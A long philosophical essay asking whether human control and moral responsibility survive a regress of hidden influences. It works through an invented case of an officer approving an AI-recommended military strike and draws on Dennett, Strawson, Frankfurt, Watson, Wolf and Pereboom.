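# Whether human control and moral responsibility survive the regress of hidden influences on decisions

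## What it means for a responsible human to be in control

People who hand consequential decisions to machines, especially in war, usually want a responsible human to stay in control. The operator is the person who starts, approves, supervises or stops a system, and whose decision should determine what it does. An old problem in the philosophy of free will casts doubt on this arrangement. Designers, employers, trainers and parents shaped the operator, other people shaped them, and so on back. According to the regress argument, control and responsibility therefore belong to no one. To judge this argument, we need some idea of what control and responsibility are, and neither word has a single settled meaning.

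In an invented case, an army uses a decision-support system, software that sifts drone footage and intercepted calls and recommends strikes. A reviewing officer must approve each strike before it goes ahead, and may refuse. An interface designer put "approve" at the top of the options and the grounds for doubt on a second screen. A commander decided how long the officer trained and how many recommendations the officer must review in an hour. Long before that, family and culture gave the officer a respect for rank and a horror of harming children. One night the officer approves a strike on a house, and the dead include a family with no part in the war. The officer was aware of the footage and the time pressure but didn't think about the order of the options. If that order affected the decision, it was a hidden influence, something that shapes a decision without the decision-maker being aware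 of it or of how it works.

The software could act on its own recommendations faster without the officer, but there are two reasons to keep one. The first is to catch errors. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, point out that a malfunctioning autonomous weapon could attack a large number of wrong targets. The second is that people want someone who can answer for the result. In 2003, early in the Iraq War, the American Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the pilots. Horowitz and Scharre cite the episode as a real instance of what they fear, a weapon that hits the wrong target when no human chose it and perhaps no human is responsible. To catch errors, the officer needs time, information and the power to refuse, but an institution that only wants someone to name as responsible can name the officer without providing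 any of these.

The British organisation Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 as part of the campaign over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. In its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013), it asked governments when human control over a weapon stops being meaningful. By May 2014 the phrase was a major theme of the United Nations talks on such weapons, though Horowitz and Scharre warned in 2015 that without a clear definition it risked being a pleasant-sounding catchphrase.

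### Control, causation and influence

In 1984, the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that A controls B if and only if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants B to be in. *What does "Meaningful Human Control" mean?*, a training card for project teams at Britain's Ministry of Defence, takes from this definition two requirements that together make A a controller: A has intentions about the state of B, and A has the ability to bring that state about.

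The word "normal" limits what the definition requires. To control the strike, the officer must be able both to make it go ahead and to prevent it, but need not be able to turn the missile round in the air. "Whichever" makes the definition stricter than it looks, because it concerns what A could bring about, not just what A got. Suppose the software launched every recommended strike after sixty seconds, whatever the officer pressed. An officer who wanted the strike would see it happen but would have no control over it, and might never find out that the button did nothing.

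Ability also includes know-how. The training card uses an example from Deane Baker, who writes on the ethics of autonomous weapons. If a device has an unlabelled off switch and a user does not know it is there, that user cannot control the device, although a better-informed user could. The card adds that control need not be absolute. Anyone can suddenly fall ill, but we do not conclude from this that healthy people control nothing.

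Miller (2025) sets more demanding conditions. A controlling agent must cause the controlled thing to act, take in data, use that data to select among options, and use feedback to monitor and correct what happens. It must also act with some independence of other controlling agents, at least in its key tasks, so it cannot be under another's complete or nearly complete control. If the commander could dictate every verdict, the officer would fail this last condition. But Miller treats control in general as a matter of degree, and he requires only that the agent's independence be more than negligible. Someone who has been taught and trained can have that much independence, unless a further argument shows otherwise.

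*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) uses a wider notion of control, tied to setting and achieving goals, because dictating what other things do is not enough. A farmer who cannot cook, for example, stays hungry even after a great harvest. By this standard, the officer might have perfect command of "approve" and "refuse" and still lack control, if the goal is to spare civilians and the footage is too poor to tell who is in the house. This is a good point about why people want control. But Dennett's formula is easier to use in a dispute about who settles a particular decision, because one has to specify A and B before applying it.

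Controlling something requires much more than causing it. Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, illustrates the difference with remote control and ballistic trajectories. Someone who throws a stone causes its whole flight but cannot steer it after letting go, while the pilot of a remote-controlled aircraft can keep correcting its course. Many people helped cause the officer's approval of the strike, possibly including the grandmother who taught the officer to respect rank, though she had no wishes about the strike.

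Influence is harder to classify, because an influencer may well have wishes. Suppose the interface designer wants quick approvals and makes them more likely by putting "approve" on top. To control the decision, the designer would have to be able to get either an approval or a refusal from this officer, whichever the designer wanted. The designer can't do that if the officer refuses on seeing a school in the footage. Strong enough influence could become control, but the formula doesn't specify how strong it would have to be.

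A person in the loop may have very little control. Horowitz and Scharre describe someone in a room who must press a button whenever a light bulb goes on, and each press fires a weapon. This falls far short of meaningful human control, because the person knows nothing about the target or the consequences. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) require that a system respond to human moral reasons and that its outcomes be traceable to a suitable human. They add that even someone who makes a real and intentional contribution may lack meaningful control if they lack the psychological capacity to respond well in the circumstances or are in no position to appreciate what the system can do.

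People can remain in control when machines are part of the chain. A fighter pilot who fires at an enemy beyond visual range may have only seconds to decide, relies wholly on sensors and computers for information, and leaves the guidance of the missile to another computer. Horowitz and Scharre still count the pilot as in control, because the pilot uses that information to judge whether the attack is lawful and appropriate. At least 30 countries own defensive systems that can shoot down incoming missiles without a human decision for each one. People control these systems by setting the rules of engagement, switching the systems on, and watching them so that they can switch them off. The reviewing officer has less control than the pilot but more than the person with the light bulb, and how much depends a good deal on the tempo the commander sets.

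### Kinds of responsibility

"Responsible" is at least as ambiguous as "in control". Caruso and Pereboom, in *Moral Responsibility Reconsidered*, begin with causal responsibility, which means being a cause. In this sense, Hurricane Katrina was responsible for the destruction of New Orleans, and an infant who is sick on a shirt is responsible for ruining it. The officer, the designer, the commander and the missile all have causal responsibility for the deaths in the house.

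Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position. The reviewing officer has it from the day of appointment, before any strike, and Caruso and Pereboom are willing to attribute it to an AI that locates and detonates landmines. An army that declares its reviewing officers "responsible for" all strikes may be merely assigning them duties.

The conditions for legal liability depend on the branch of law. Civil liability obliges a party to pay for damage and need not involve any intention, as when somebody's pet injures a visitor. Criminal responsibility usually has stricter conditions, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven list as knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. They warn that holding people legally responsible when they lacked the relevant control may be unfair and hard to enforce in court. A legislature could make the officer liable for every approved strike,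 but that would not settle whether the officer did anything wrong.

Answerability is closer to what people usually mean when they ask for a responsible human. Someone is answerable for an action if it is connected to their capacity for evaluative judgment in such a way that others may demand a justification. It is reasonable to ask the officer, but not the missile, "Why did you decide to do that?" If the reasons are bad, the questioner may then ask for an apology or for reform. Pereboom defends this practice by appealing to its future benefits, namely protecting possible victims, helping to repair relationships and improving the wrongdoer.

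A person is responsible in the basic desert sense if they deserve blame or praise just for having knowingly done wrong or right, whatever good the blame or praise does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes a test for basic desert in which an all-knowing judge hands out rewards and punishments after death, when they can no longer deter or teach anyone. If that judge ought to treat the officer even slightly worse because of the strike, the reason can only be basic desert. Caruso and Pereboom hold that no one is ever responsible in this sense. By their account, Dennett accepts that people deserve blame and praise but denies that this desert is basic, since he justifies the whole practice of blaming and praising by its good consequences.

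Another sense of responsibility, attributability, requires only that an action reflect who the person is. Albert Einstein told an interviewer in 1929 that he claimed credit for nothing, because forces beyond his control had determined everything. Caruso and Pereboom agree with him about credit but are willing to call him an exceptionally original thinker. Similarly, the approval might show that the officer was deferential or careless even if nobody deserves blame for it. An argument that rules out one of these kinds of responsibility may therefore not rule out the others, so it matters which kind the regress argument is about.

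### The control condition and the knowledge condition

Philosophers usually hold that a person is morally responsible for an action if and only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the knowledge condition with John, who presses a button on a wall. The button starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. But he may not have one if his ignorance was his own fault, for instance because he threw away the operating booklet unread.

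John's case suggests that a blameworthy person plausibly has to be aware of four things: what they are doing, its moral significance, its consequences, and the alternatives, though some philosophers reject the last. The officer would have to know that "approve" launches a strike rather than merely forwarding the file, that people who are not combatants may be in the house, that they may die, and that the officer can refuse. None of this requires the officer to know how their own mind works, such as why the top option looked attractive. A hidden influence therefore affects the knowledge condition only indirectly, by keeping the officer unaware of one of the four things, as when a layout buries the grounds for doubt and the officer doesn't realise that a family might be inside. If hidden influence threatens responsibility more generally, it must do so through the control condition.

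The line between the conditions is not perfectly clear. Baker's unlabelled switch makes knowledge look like part of control, and the *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* record that some philosophers hold this view. Treating knowledge and control as separate conditions is more common, and makes it easier to see what has gone wrong in a given case.

### Autonomy and determinism

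Controlling a strike is different from controlling one's own decision about it. Philosophers use "autonomy" to mean governing oneself by values and judgments that are one's own, whereas an "autonomous" weapon merely operates without further human intervention. The regress argument is about whether the officer controls the decision to press the button, and it can be made even if the button works and the officer knew what it did.

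This argument is related to the older dispute about determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. If determinism is true, the approval followed from events before the officer was born and laws that nobody chose. Incompatibilists conclude that nobody is free or morally responsible if determinism is true. Libertarians are incompatibilists who believe that we are free and that determinism is therefore false. Compatibilists hold that people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true. Many present-day compatibilists identify the relevant freedom with a capacity for rational control. The best-known version is guidance control, roughly the power to act from a process that is one's own and responds to reasons.

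Compatibilism is the majority view among philosophers. Dennett (2017), in *Reflections on Sam Harris' "Free Will"*, cites a 2009 survey in which just over 59 per cent accepted it, against 13 per cent for libertarianism and 12 per cent for hard determinism, the view that determinism is true and therefore nobody has free will. But a majority can be wrong, and some sceptics, including Pereboom, think that people lack basic desert whether or not determinism is true, so a random event in the officer's brain would not provide it.

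Control and responsibility do not always go together, whatever one's view of determinism. Suppose an enemy had doctored the footage so that the family looked like gunmen. The officer could still have stopped the strike by refusing, but few people would blame an officer who had no way of detecting the fraud. Or suppose the officer had ignored an order to rest, came on duty after two nights without sleep, and pressed the top option in a daze. The officer would have had little control over the decision by then, but may well be to blame for it because of having taken the shift. Whether the officer controls the decision to strike the house is therefore a separate question from whether the officer is responsible for it.

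## The regress argument, premise by premise

The regress argument has two versions that are easy to confuse. The first, about control, is that because other people shaped the officer's decision, nobody was in control of the strike. The second, about responsibility, is that because the officer did not choose the character behind the decision, the officer cannot deserve blame. Both trace the decision back through the officer's upbringing, but one can accept either and reject the other.

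### The controller regress

The version about control has no standard statement, so the following is a reconstruction.

1. The officer's decision depended on the information, options and values that the officer had at the time.
2. Other people shaped these. The designer laid out the screen, the commander set the pace, and the officer's family taught respect for rank.
3. Anyone who shapes what a person decides from controls that person's decision.
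4. If someone higher up controls a decision, the person lower down does not.
5. So the officer does not control the decision to approve the strike.
6. The designer, the commander and the family also acted on information, options and values that others had shaped, so they were not in control either.
7. The chain goes back without end, or it ends in something that nobody controls, such as genes or the weather.
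8. So no human being controls the decision.

The conclusion depends on steps 3 and 4, which are easy to leave unstated. Step 3, the shaping premise, equates influence with control. Without it, the argument shows only that the officer's decision was influenced by earlier events. Step 4, the exclusion premise, allows each decision only one controller. Otherwise, the commander and the officer could both control whether the strike goes ahead, much as a learner driver and an instructor with a second brake pedal can both stop the car.

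In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*, the psychologist B. F. Skinner (1971) quotes a passage from Jean-Jacques Rousseau that relies on both premises. Rousseau advises teachers to let a child believe that he is in control, although it is the teacher "who really controls", because the teacher can arrange everything in the child's surroundings. That reason is the shaping premise. The word "really" implies that the child's control is only apparent, which is the exclusion premise. But Rousseau's teacher also foresees every step the child takes, and the child wants only what the teacher wants him to want. An interface designer who put "approve" at the top of a list has nothing like this power, so the example makes the shaping premise seem more plausible than it is.

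Skinner also asked who would control the controllers. He suggested that the answer should be a "what" rather than a "who" (reprinted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation in *Recent Issues. Chapter 11*, 2019). Presumably he meant that the chain ends in circumstances rather than in another person.

This is a natural way for the chain to end, but it creates a problem for the argument. According to the exclusion premise, people lose control only when another controller stands above them. A controller needs intentions as well as abilities, as *What does "Meaningful Human Control" mean?* points out in explaining Dennett's definition, and genes and climates have no intentions. So nothing in the eight steps takes control away from a remote ancestor whose values came entirely from genes, climate and chance. By the shaping premise, that ancestor would control tonight's strike, which is absurd. An endless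 chain would avoid the problem, but human beings have not existed forever.

A defender could reply that any shaping removes control, even shaping by things that control nothing. That claim is much stronger than the exclusion premise and needs its own argument. It is close to the claim that nobody controls a decision that has causes. The exclusion premise itself is plausible only in extreme cases, such as a commander who can dictate every verdict. The shaping premise depends on what the shaper intends and can bring about.

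### Strawson's Basic Argument

The version about responsibility has a much more distinguished history. Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, calls it the Basic Argument and traces its central idea to Nietzsche. The argument is that nothing can be the cause of itself. To be truly responsible for their actions, people would have to be the causes of themselves, at least in certain crucial mental respects. So nobody is truly responsible for anything.

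The longer version begins with actions that people perform for a reason. What someone does for a reason depends on how they are mentally, so to be truly responsible for the action they must be truly responsible for how they are mentally, at least in some respects. Strawson adds that they must have brought this about by conscious, explicit choice, not merely caused it. But nobody can make such a choice without already having some preferences, values or ideals to choose by, which Strawson calls principles of choice, P1. To be truly responsible for choosing by P1, the person must have chosen P1 too, using still earlier principles, P2. The same is true of P2, and so on. True responsibility would therefore require completing an infinite series of choices, which is impossible.

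Suppose the officer approved the strike out of respect for rank, and had partly cultivated that respect. At eighteen, the officer disliked being rebellious and resolved to become more obedient. This was a real choice about character, but the officer made it out of admiration for an uncle in the army and a wish to belong. If the officer had also chosen to admire the uncle, some earlier preference must have guided that choice. A few steps further back, the officer was a small child who had chosen nothing. Strawson accepts that people can change themselves, but argues that how they try to change, and how far they succeed, depend on how they already are.

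Strawson's argument does not depend on determinism. If a random event in the officer's brain had settled the decision, the officer would be no more responsible for that event than for an inherited temperament. The libertarian philosopher Robert Kane holds that people make themselves through hard choices, such as those between duty and desire, in which the outcome of their effort is partly undetermined. Strawson asks why a person whose undetermined effort turns out well is not just lucky. Other philosophers suppose that the self is separate from character and decides independently of it. Strawson answers that such a self would still decide as it does because of the way it is, and that it did not make itself that way.

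The argument also works without designers or commanders. An officer whose character came wholly from genes and accidents would be in the same position as one whose teachers had carefully moulded it. An army could remove every hidden influence from its software without making the officer any more responsible in Strawson's sense. Anyone worried specifically about hidden influence therefore needs a different argument.

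Strawson uses heaven and hell to explain which kind of responsibility he means. If people have it, then it at least makes sense to suppose that some of them could justly suffer eternal torment and others justly enjoy eternal bliss. One can understand this without believing in either place. *Luck swallows everything* (1998), his article for Times Higher Education, says less dramatically that people have this responsibility if punishing and rewarding them can be fair without any practical justification. This is close to basic desert, and it doesn't cover who should explain the strike to an inquiry or who should pay compensation.

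Strawson thinks most people believe they have this responsibility because of how ordinary choices feel. In his example, someone on the way to buy a cake with their last ten pounds meets a person collecting for Oxfam on the steps of the shop. What they do next seems completely up to them, and Strawson thinks it would still seem that way even if they accepted his argument. He reports that in fifteen years only two of the students he discussed the argument with rejected it. That is some evidence that its premises are attractive, though students may be more inclined to accept an argument when they hear it from its best-known defender.

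### Luck in character

Critics usually attack the premise that responsibility for an action requires responsibility for the character behind it. Compatibilists deny this premise and hold that people are responsible for what they do so long as they are free of certain constraints, such as threats, kleptomania or post-hypnotic commands. Strawson grants that this is a genuine kind of responsibility, but thinks it could never make punishment ultimately just. He accepts the premise mainly because ordinary moral thought contains it, at least in a half-conscious form. He also cites philosophers who seem to have believed it, including Kant, who wrote that people must make themselves good or evil.

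Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, replies that ordinary moral thought is divided. He appeals to constitutive luck, which is luck in having features that one did not bring about. In his example, two citizens would each freely help a beggar if they had been lucky in their upbringing. Only one of them was, and only that one stops to help. Most of us think the helper deserves more praise, even though luck explains the difference. We also tend to think that people cannot deserve more or less because of things outside their control. The first thought contradicts Strawson's premise and the second seems to support it, so Strawson cannot establish the premise just by appealing to common sense.

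Hartman then argues that common sense does not support the premise. People are plausibly responsible only for what is in their control, but it does not follow that nothing outside their control may affect what they are responsible for. If it did, the officer could be responsible for the strike only if the officer had control over whether a meteorite destroyed the Earth that afternoon. Hartman admits that Strawson requires less than this, namely responsibility for the mental features that explain the action. But even an infinitely old being could not meet that requirement, because it would have to perform some first act that made it responsible for itself, and it would already have to be responsible for itself when it performed that act. Hartman concludes that the premise is either false of the responsibility we believe we have or true of a kind nobody ever believed in.

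He describes a gradual beginning instead of a regress. A child becomes able to understand moral reasons and act on them, and is then slightly responsible for a few actions. Those actions help to form the child's character, so the child becomes slightly responsible for that too. This continues until, if all goes well, the person is fully responsible. On this view, the officer's resolution at eighteen to be obedient matters, even though the officer had not chosen everything that led to it.

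Hartman also suggests why Strawson's premise is tempting. In an example by the philosopher Susan Wolf, JoJo is the favourite son of a sadistic dictator and grows up to torture people on a whim, as his father did. JoJo's upbringing seems to excuse him at least partly, and it is easy to infer that everyone's upbringing excuses them. But Hartman thinks JoJo has an excuse because his upbringing damaged his grasp of moral reasons. Other constitutive luck gives people that grasp, which nobody could have freely chosen to acquire. Some constitutive luck, such as a taste for green curry, doesn't affect it. The officer's horror of harming children probably helps the officer to see moral reasons. Respect for rank is harmless unless it goes so deep that the officer can't take a reason to refuse seriously.

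This diagnosis is persuasive, but as Hartman himself says, it doesn't refute the premise. Luck might be necessary for responsibility in one way and still rule it out in another. Strawson also has a reply to any account on which people gradually earn their responsibility. In the Times Higher Education article, he says that even someone who struggles hard to become a better person is lucky, because not everyone has a character that disposes them to make the effort. Neil Levy, another sceptic, adds luck at the time of a decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his examples: a mood, a lapse of attention, or a chance feature of the surroundings that influences deliberation. The order of the buttons on the officer's screen could be such a feature. Since this kind of luck also affects the choices by which people reshape themselves, Levy concludes that "we cannot undo the effects of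 luck with more luck".

In *Responsibility-Foundation*, Kershnar and Kelly object to the idea that responsibility can begin gradually. They argue that if anyone is responsible, something must first make them so, either their psychology or a decision. A psychology is not enough, because an adult who had just come into existence with a personality would not deserve blame for their first act. A decision is not enough either, because it comes either from a psychology for which the person is not responsible or from nowhere. They add that repeating the cycle of psychology and decision cannot produce responsibility if no single cycle does.

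This last step needs more support, because a whole can have properties that its parts lack. For example, the sentence "the house is empty" is true or false, though none of its words is. Kershnar and Kelly instead compare responsibility to the value of things that are good only as a means to something else. Such things would be worthless if nothing were good in itself. If that comparison is right, their argument succeeds, but Hartman can fairly ask why it is right. So Strawson's premise remains unproved, though it keeps much of its appeal because it seems unfair to make people suffer for what luck has made of them.

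### Two kinds of self-creation

Klemick, in *Two Sorts of Self-Creation*, asks whether the self-creation that Strawson demands would be any use to us. A self that chose all its values would have to make its first choice without any. It would have no reason to choose kindness over cruelty, so its choice would hardly be a moral one. Even if this self knew the moral reasons that bind every rational being, Klemick argues, it could not sensibly choose a career, because morality doesn't dictate one. It could choose a spouse only by calculating where the moral benefits would be greatest, which Klemick thinks is unacceptable.

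People start with desires and values that often conflict, and they strengthen some of them by acting on them. An officer who once refuses a doubtful strike and stands by the refusal may come to care more about civilians and less about the commander's approval. People can also try to put into words what matters most to them, and the attempt can change what they care about. In Klemick's view, values and actions influence each other, and neither is more fundamental. He argues that this gives us a self with a history, which we can recognise as our own, whereas a bare self would have no history.

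Klemick expects Strawson to reply that this shows how thoroughly other people and places have made us. He answers, following the philosopher Charles Taylor, that nobody could become a person without learning a language from others. That is a good answer to someone who wants to be free of all influence, but Strawson's complaint is about fairness. If two children learn their language in different homes, and one grows up kind and the other cruel, does the cruel one deserve to suffer for it? Klemick concedes that some people never overcome their worst desires. Actions shape values as well as the reverse, but this doesn't help his case much, because everyone has an inherited temperament before they make their first choice.

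Strawson can agree that the bare self would be useless, since he thinks it is impossible. Klemick's argument is better as a reason not to mind lacking the impossible kind of self-creation. If that kind would not have given us anything we want, we lose little without it, and the modest kind is still available.

### Doing without basic desert

Some philosophers accept that nobody has basic desert and ask how much of our moral practice would have to go. Pereboom is the most prominent of them, though he argues for the conclusion differently, partly from cases of manipulation. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, he gives up resentment and indignation because he thinks they presuppose that the wrongdoer deserves them. He keeps a forward-looking kind of blame. According to *Free Will Skepticism and Obligation Skepticism*, Dana Nelkin's commentary on his book, this involves asking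 people to explain their reasoning, telling them that what they did was wrong, and asking them to try to lose the disposition to do it again.

If determinism is true and leaves people no alternatives, Pereboom thinks it is unfair to tell the officer "You ought to have refused" as a demand, because the officer could not have refused. One can still say it would be good if the officer refused such strikes in future, and recommend doing so, especially if saying this may help bring it about. Pereboom also still calls some actions wrong, by which he roughly means that they were so much worse than the other options that people would be justified in protesting against them. He justifies such protest largely by the same future benefits he uses to defend answerability.

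An army wants an accountable operator partly so that someone can recognise a bad recommendation and refuse it. Basic desert is irrelevant to that purpose. *Free Will Skeptics Can Have Their Basic Desert and Eat It Too* notes that answerability, as Pereboom understands it, depends on responsiveness to reasons, which he thinks people can have without free will. According to *Precis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, he also holds that people can deliberate rationally while believing that their actions have determining causes. An officer who agreed with Pereboom could still study the footage and change their mind.

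The army also wants someone who will look after the decision and answer for it afterwards. The sceptic Bruce Waller calls looking after a decision "take-charge responsibility". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a person who takes on organising a conference. If a snowstorm ruins the event, whether the organiser deserves blame is a separate question. Similarly, the officer can take charge of the review. If it goes wrong, the officer can explain the decision to investigators and to relatives of the dead, apologise, and accept retraining or removal from the post. Sceptics can also support penalties that deter others or keep a dangerous person from doing more harm.

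They cannot offer retribution. If the relatives want the officer to suffer simply for what the officer did, Pereboom has to tell them that nobody deserves that. Whether this is a serious loss depends on what one thinks accountability is for. An army that wants fewer families killed loses little, but someone who believes that justice requires wrongdoers to suffer will find the remaining forms of accountability inadequate.

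A more practical worry is that blaming an innocent person could sometimes be useful. Suppose it would calm an important ally to blame an officer who had no way of knowing that the footage was false. Someone who believes in basic desert can object at once that the officer doesn't deserve it. Pereboom's theory is a form of consequentialism, on which actions are better or worse according to their results, and Nelkin objects that such a theory could recommend violating one person's rights to prevent more violations elsewhere. Pereboom replies that respect for rights is itself one of the good results that count. He adds that schemes like the one in the standard example, where magistrates frame an innocent person to prevent a riot, almost always come to light and destroy confidence in the courts. He admits that his view may still require revising some ordinary moral beliefs. His point about discovery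 is weaker for an army, which can classify its records, so a forward-looking system there would need firm protection for officers who did nothing wrong.

### Ordinary control

Even if the Basic Argument is sound, the officer may be fully in control of the strike. Strawson accepts in the Times Higher Education article that people are free in a clear and important sense. When nothing constrains them, they can choose and do what they want or think best, given how they are. He denies only that this is enough for ultimate responsibility. Dennett's definition of control likewise does not specify where the controller's wants came from, so a pilot who never chose to love flying can still control the plane.

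Replacing "responsible for" with "in control of" in Strawson's argument does not rescue the controller regress. The crucial premise would then be that people control what they do only if they control how they are, and this lacks the support that Strawson's own premise has. His premise is appealing because it seems unfair to punish people for their luck, but whether the officer can stop the strike is not a question of fairness. It depends on whether the "refuse" button works, how much time there is, and what the officer knows and can take in. A layout that keeps the officer from noticing a school next to the house reduces the officer's control, and the army can fix the layout. Not having chosen their own childhood does not affect whether the officer can see the school.

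## When a choice is still one's own despite its causes

The officer's respect for rank came from other people, but it doesn't follow that the officer's decisions are theirs. Compatibilists need to explain when a decision is a person's own without requiring that person to have chosen everything behind it. They have variously proposed that one can stop tracing a decision back at a wholehearted commitment, a set of values, a sane mind, or a decision process that responds to reasons.

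### Desires about desires

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug or work. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or to be free of, a first-order desire. Frankfurt uses "will" to mean the first-order desire that actually moves a person to act. A second-order volition is a desire for a particular first-order desire to be one's will. A doctor who treats addicts would have a second-order desire but not a second-order volition if he wanted to feel a craving for the drug, in order to understand his patients, without wanting to act on it.

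Frankfurt imagines three addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible. The unwilling addict wants to act on his desire to abstain, so when he gives in, he can say that the craving moved him against his will. The wanton addict has no preference about which desire he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would restore the craving if it faded. His will isn't free, because the craving would move him whether he liked it or not. But Frankfurt thinks this addict takes the drug freely and may be morally responsible for taking it, because the craving is also the desire he wants to act on.

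Suppose the officer has doubts about the house but approves out of respect for rank. If the officer is proud of being deferential and wants deference to settle such cases, the approval is the officer's own, just as taking the drug is the willing addict's own act. An officer who is ashamed of being deferential is more like the unwilling addict, though deference is usually easier to resist than a craving.

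Frankfurt thinks it makes no difference how the officer came to be like this. He sees nothing incoherent in someone else being morally responsible for a person's having a free will. So if army trainers deliberately cultivated the officer's deference, the officer and the trainers may both be fully responsible for the approval. Frankfurt compares this to two people, unaware of each other, who flick separate switches for the same light at the same moment. Neither is solely responsible for the light going on, but each is fully responsible. If he is right, showing that the trainers are responsible does not show that the officer isn't.

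The order of the buttons could matter more than the training. Suppose the officer wants the evidence to settle every case, but approves one quickly because of a wish to clear the queue, helped along by the position of the "approve" button. The officer has then acted on a desire they did not want to act on, and may never find out. On Frankfurt's account, the problem is this mismatch in the officer's own mind at the time, and it would be the same if the buttons had ended up in that order by accident.

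### Why stop at the second order?

If a first-order desire becomes the officer's own only when the officer endorses it, the endorsement seems to need endorsing too. The officer would have to want deference to win, and also want to want this. Frankfurt accepts that there is no theoretical limit to these higher orders, and that someone could obsessively refuse to identify with any desire until they had formed another one above it. But he thinks the series can end without being cut off arbitrarily. Someone who wants, without reservation or conflict, to be moved by the desire to concentrate on their work has identified with that desire decisively. If asked whether they want to want this, they can properly reply that the question does not arise. Their commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so they need not consider each one separately.

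Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, doubts that second-order volitions can make a desire someone's own. They are themselves only desires, so adding them to a conflict just adds more competing desires. A person could be as indifferent to which of their second-order desires wins as the wanton addict is to which of his cravings wins. If a "decisive commitment" merely means that the person won't form desires of a still higher order, Watson calls it "arbitrary." And if the commitment is what makes a desire someone's own, the ranking of desires into orders doesn't explain ownership. People usually commit themselves to courses of action rather than to desires, and they ask what is most worth doing before they ask which of their desires should move them.

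Peeters notes in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt later acknowledged a weakness in his account of decisiveness. Frankfurt then drew a new comparison, with checking a sum. A person could go on checking forever, but at some point may be confident that every further check would give the same answer. Stopping for that reason is not arbitrary, whereas stopping out of boredom would be.

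Frankfurt's answer to the charge of arbitrariness is fair, but it makes a commitment only as good as the confidence it rests on. We trust our confidence in a sum because we have learned a reliable method of addition, while our confidence in our own desires may have no similar basis. If an army trained its officers never to question obedience, they would be wholehearted about obeying and feel no need to examine that desire further. Frankfurt would accept this, since he doesn't require people to identify with a desire for good reasons, or for any reason. Anyone who thinks the training affects whether the officers' choices are their own will require more than wholeheartedness.

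### Values as a standpoint

Watson replaces the orders of desire with two sources of motivation. A person's valuational system consists of the principles and aims that, together with their factual beliefs, lead them to judge what is best to do. Their motivational system consists of whatever moves them to act. The two largely overlap, but hunger, anger, fear and habits of feeling left over from childhood can move people against their judgment. For example, someone raised to think divorce is wicked may still recoil from it even though they no longer see any justification for staying married. Watson says this person has an acculturated desire to stay married but does not value doing so.

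Watson's distinction can separate two officers with the same upbringing. One feels guilty at the thought of refusing but, in a calm moment, thinks that rank has nothing to do with who is in the house. If this officer approves out of guilt, the approval doesn't come from the officer's values. The other would defend respect for rank after careful thought, so for that officer it is a value, and an approval based on it is free in Watson's sense. Whether the approval is free therefore depends more on what the officer now thinks of the upbringing than on having had it.

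Watson also gives a reason why the questioning has to stop somewhere. People can reject some of their values only from the standpoint of others. If they rejected all of them at once, they would have no standpoint left to judge from and would no longer be agents. For that reason, this is a better stopping place than decisiveness. But it shows only that people cannot disown all their values together. Susan Wolf thought that Frankfurt and Watson had left open whether people deserve blame for acting on values that others gave them.

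### Sanity instead of self-creation

Wolf's 1987 essay *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility* groups Frankfurt, Watson and Charles Taylor as defenders of a "deep self" view. They hold that people are responsible when their actions come from their will and their will comes from a deeper self, which may consist of higher-order desires, values or a character open to self-assessment. Wolf asks who is responsible for the deeper self. Sider's *Wolf on Freedom* quotes her observation that the "I" that steps back to examine what parents and teachers taught is itself their product.

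Wolf's counterexample is JoJo, a dictator's son who tortures people on a whim. Nobody coerces him, and when he asks himself whether he really wants to be this sort of person, he answers emphatically that he does, because his way of life expresses his deepest ideal. He therefore passes both Frankfurt's test and Watson's. Wolf still thinks it "dubious at best" that he is responsible, because it is unclear whether anyone with his childhood could have turned out differently.

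Wolf argues that not everything responsibility requires is a kind of control. We may simply need to be a certain way, whether or not we had the power to become so. Requiring JoJo to have controlled the making of his deepest self would lead back to Strawson's impossible demand. Wolf thinks he lacks sanity, which she defines as the minimal ability to recognise and appreciate the world for what it is, in moral as well as factual matters. Sane people can see what is wrong with their values and correct them, so they can escape their upbringing in a way that JoJo cannot. Wolf applies the same reasoning to slave owners in the 1850s and Nazis in the 1930s, whom she considers less than fully responsible because their societies had encouraged their mistakes.

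On this view, the regress stops at an ability that people may owe entirely to others. Sider points out that good and bad "brainwashing" therefore affect freedom differently. If two children have equally little say in their upbringing, but only one has parents who teach false values, only that child loses freedom. This sounds odd, but it would be just as odd to say that the officer lost freedom by learning to feel horror at harming children.

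Wolf developed the idea further in *Freedom Within Reason* (1990), where she holds that responsibility requires the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons (Russell 2024, *Deep Responsibility and "Morality"*). A swimmer who cannot bring herself to do anything but save a drowning child still deserves praise, but people deserve blame only if they could have done better. Wolf's example is Rose, a professor who watches television when she ought to be marking papers. Rose is to blame because she knows what she ought to do and nothing in her psychology prevents her from doing it.

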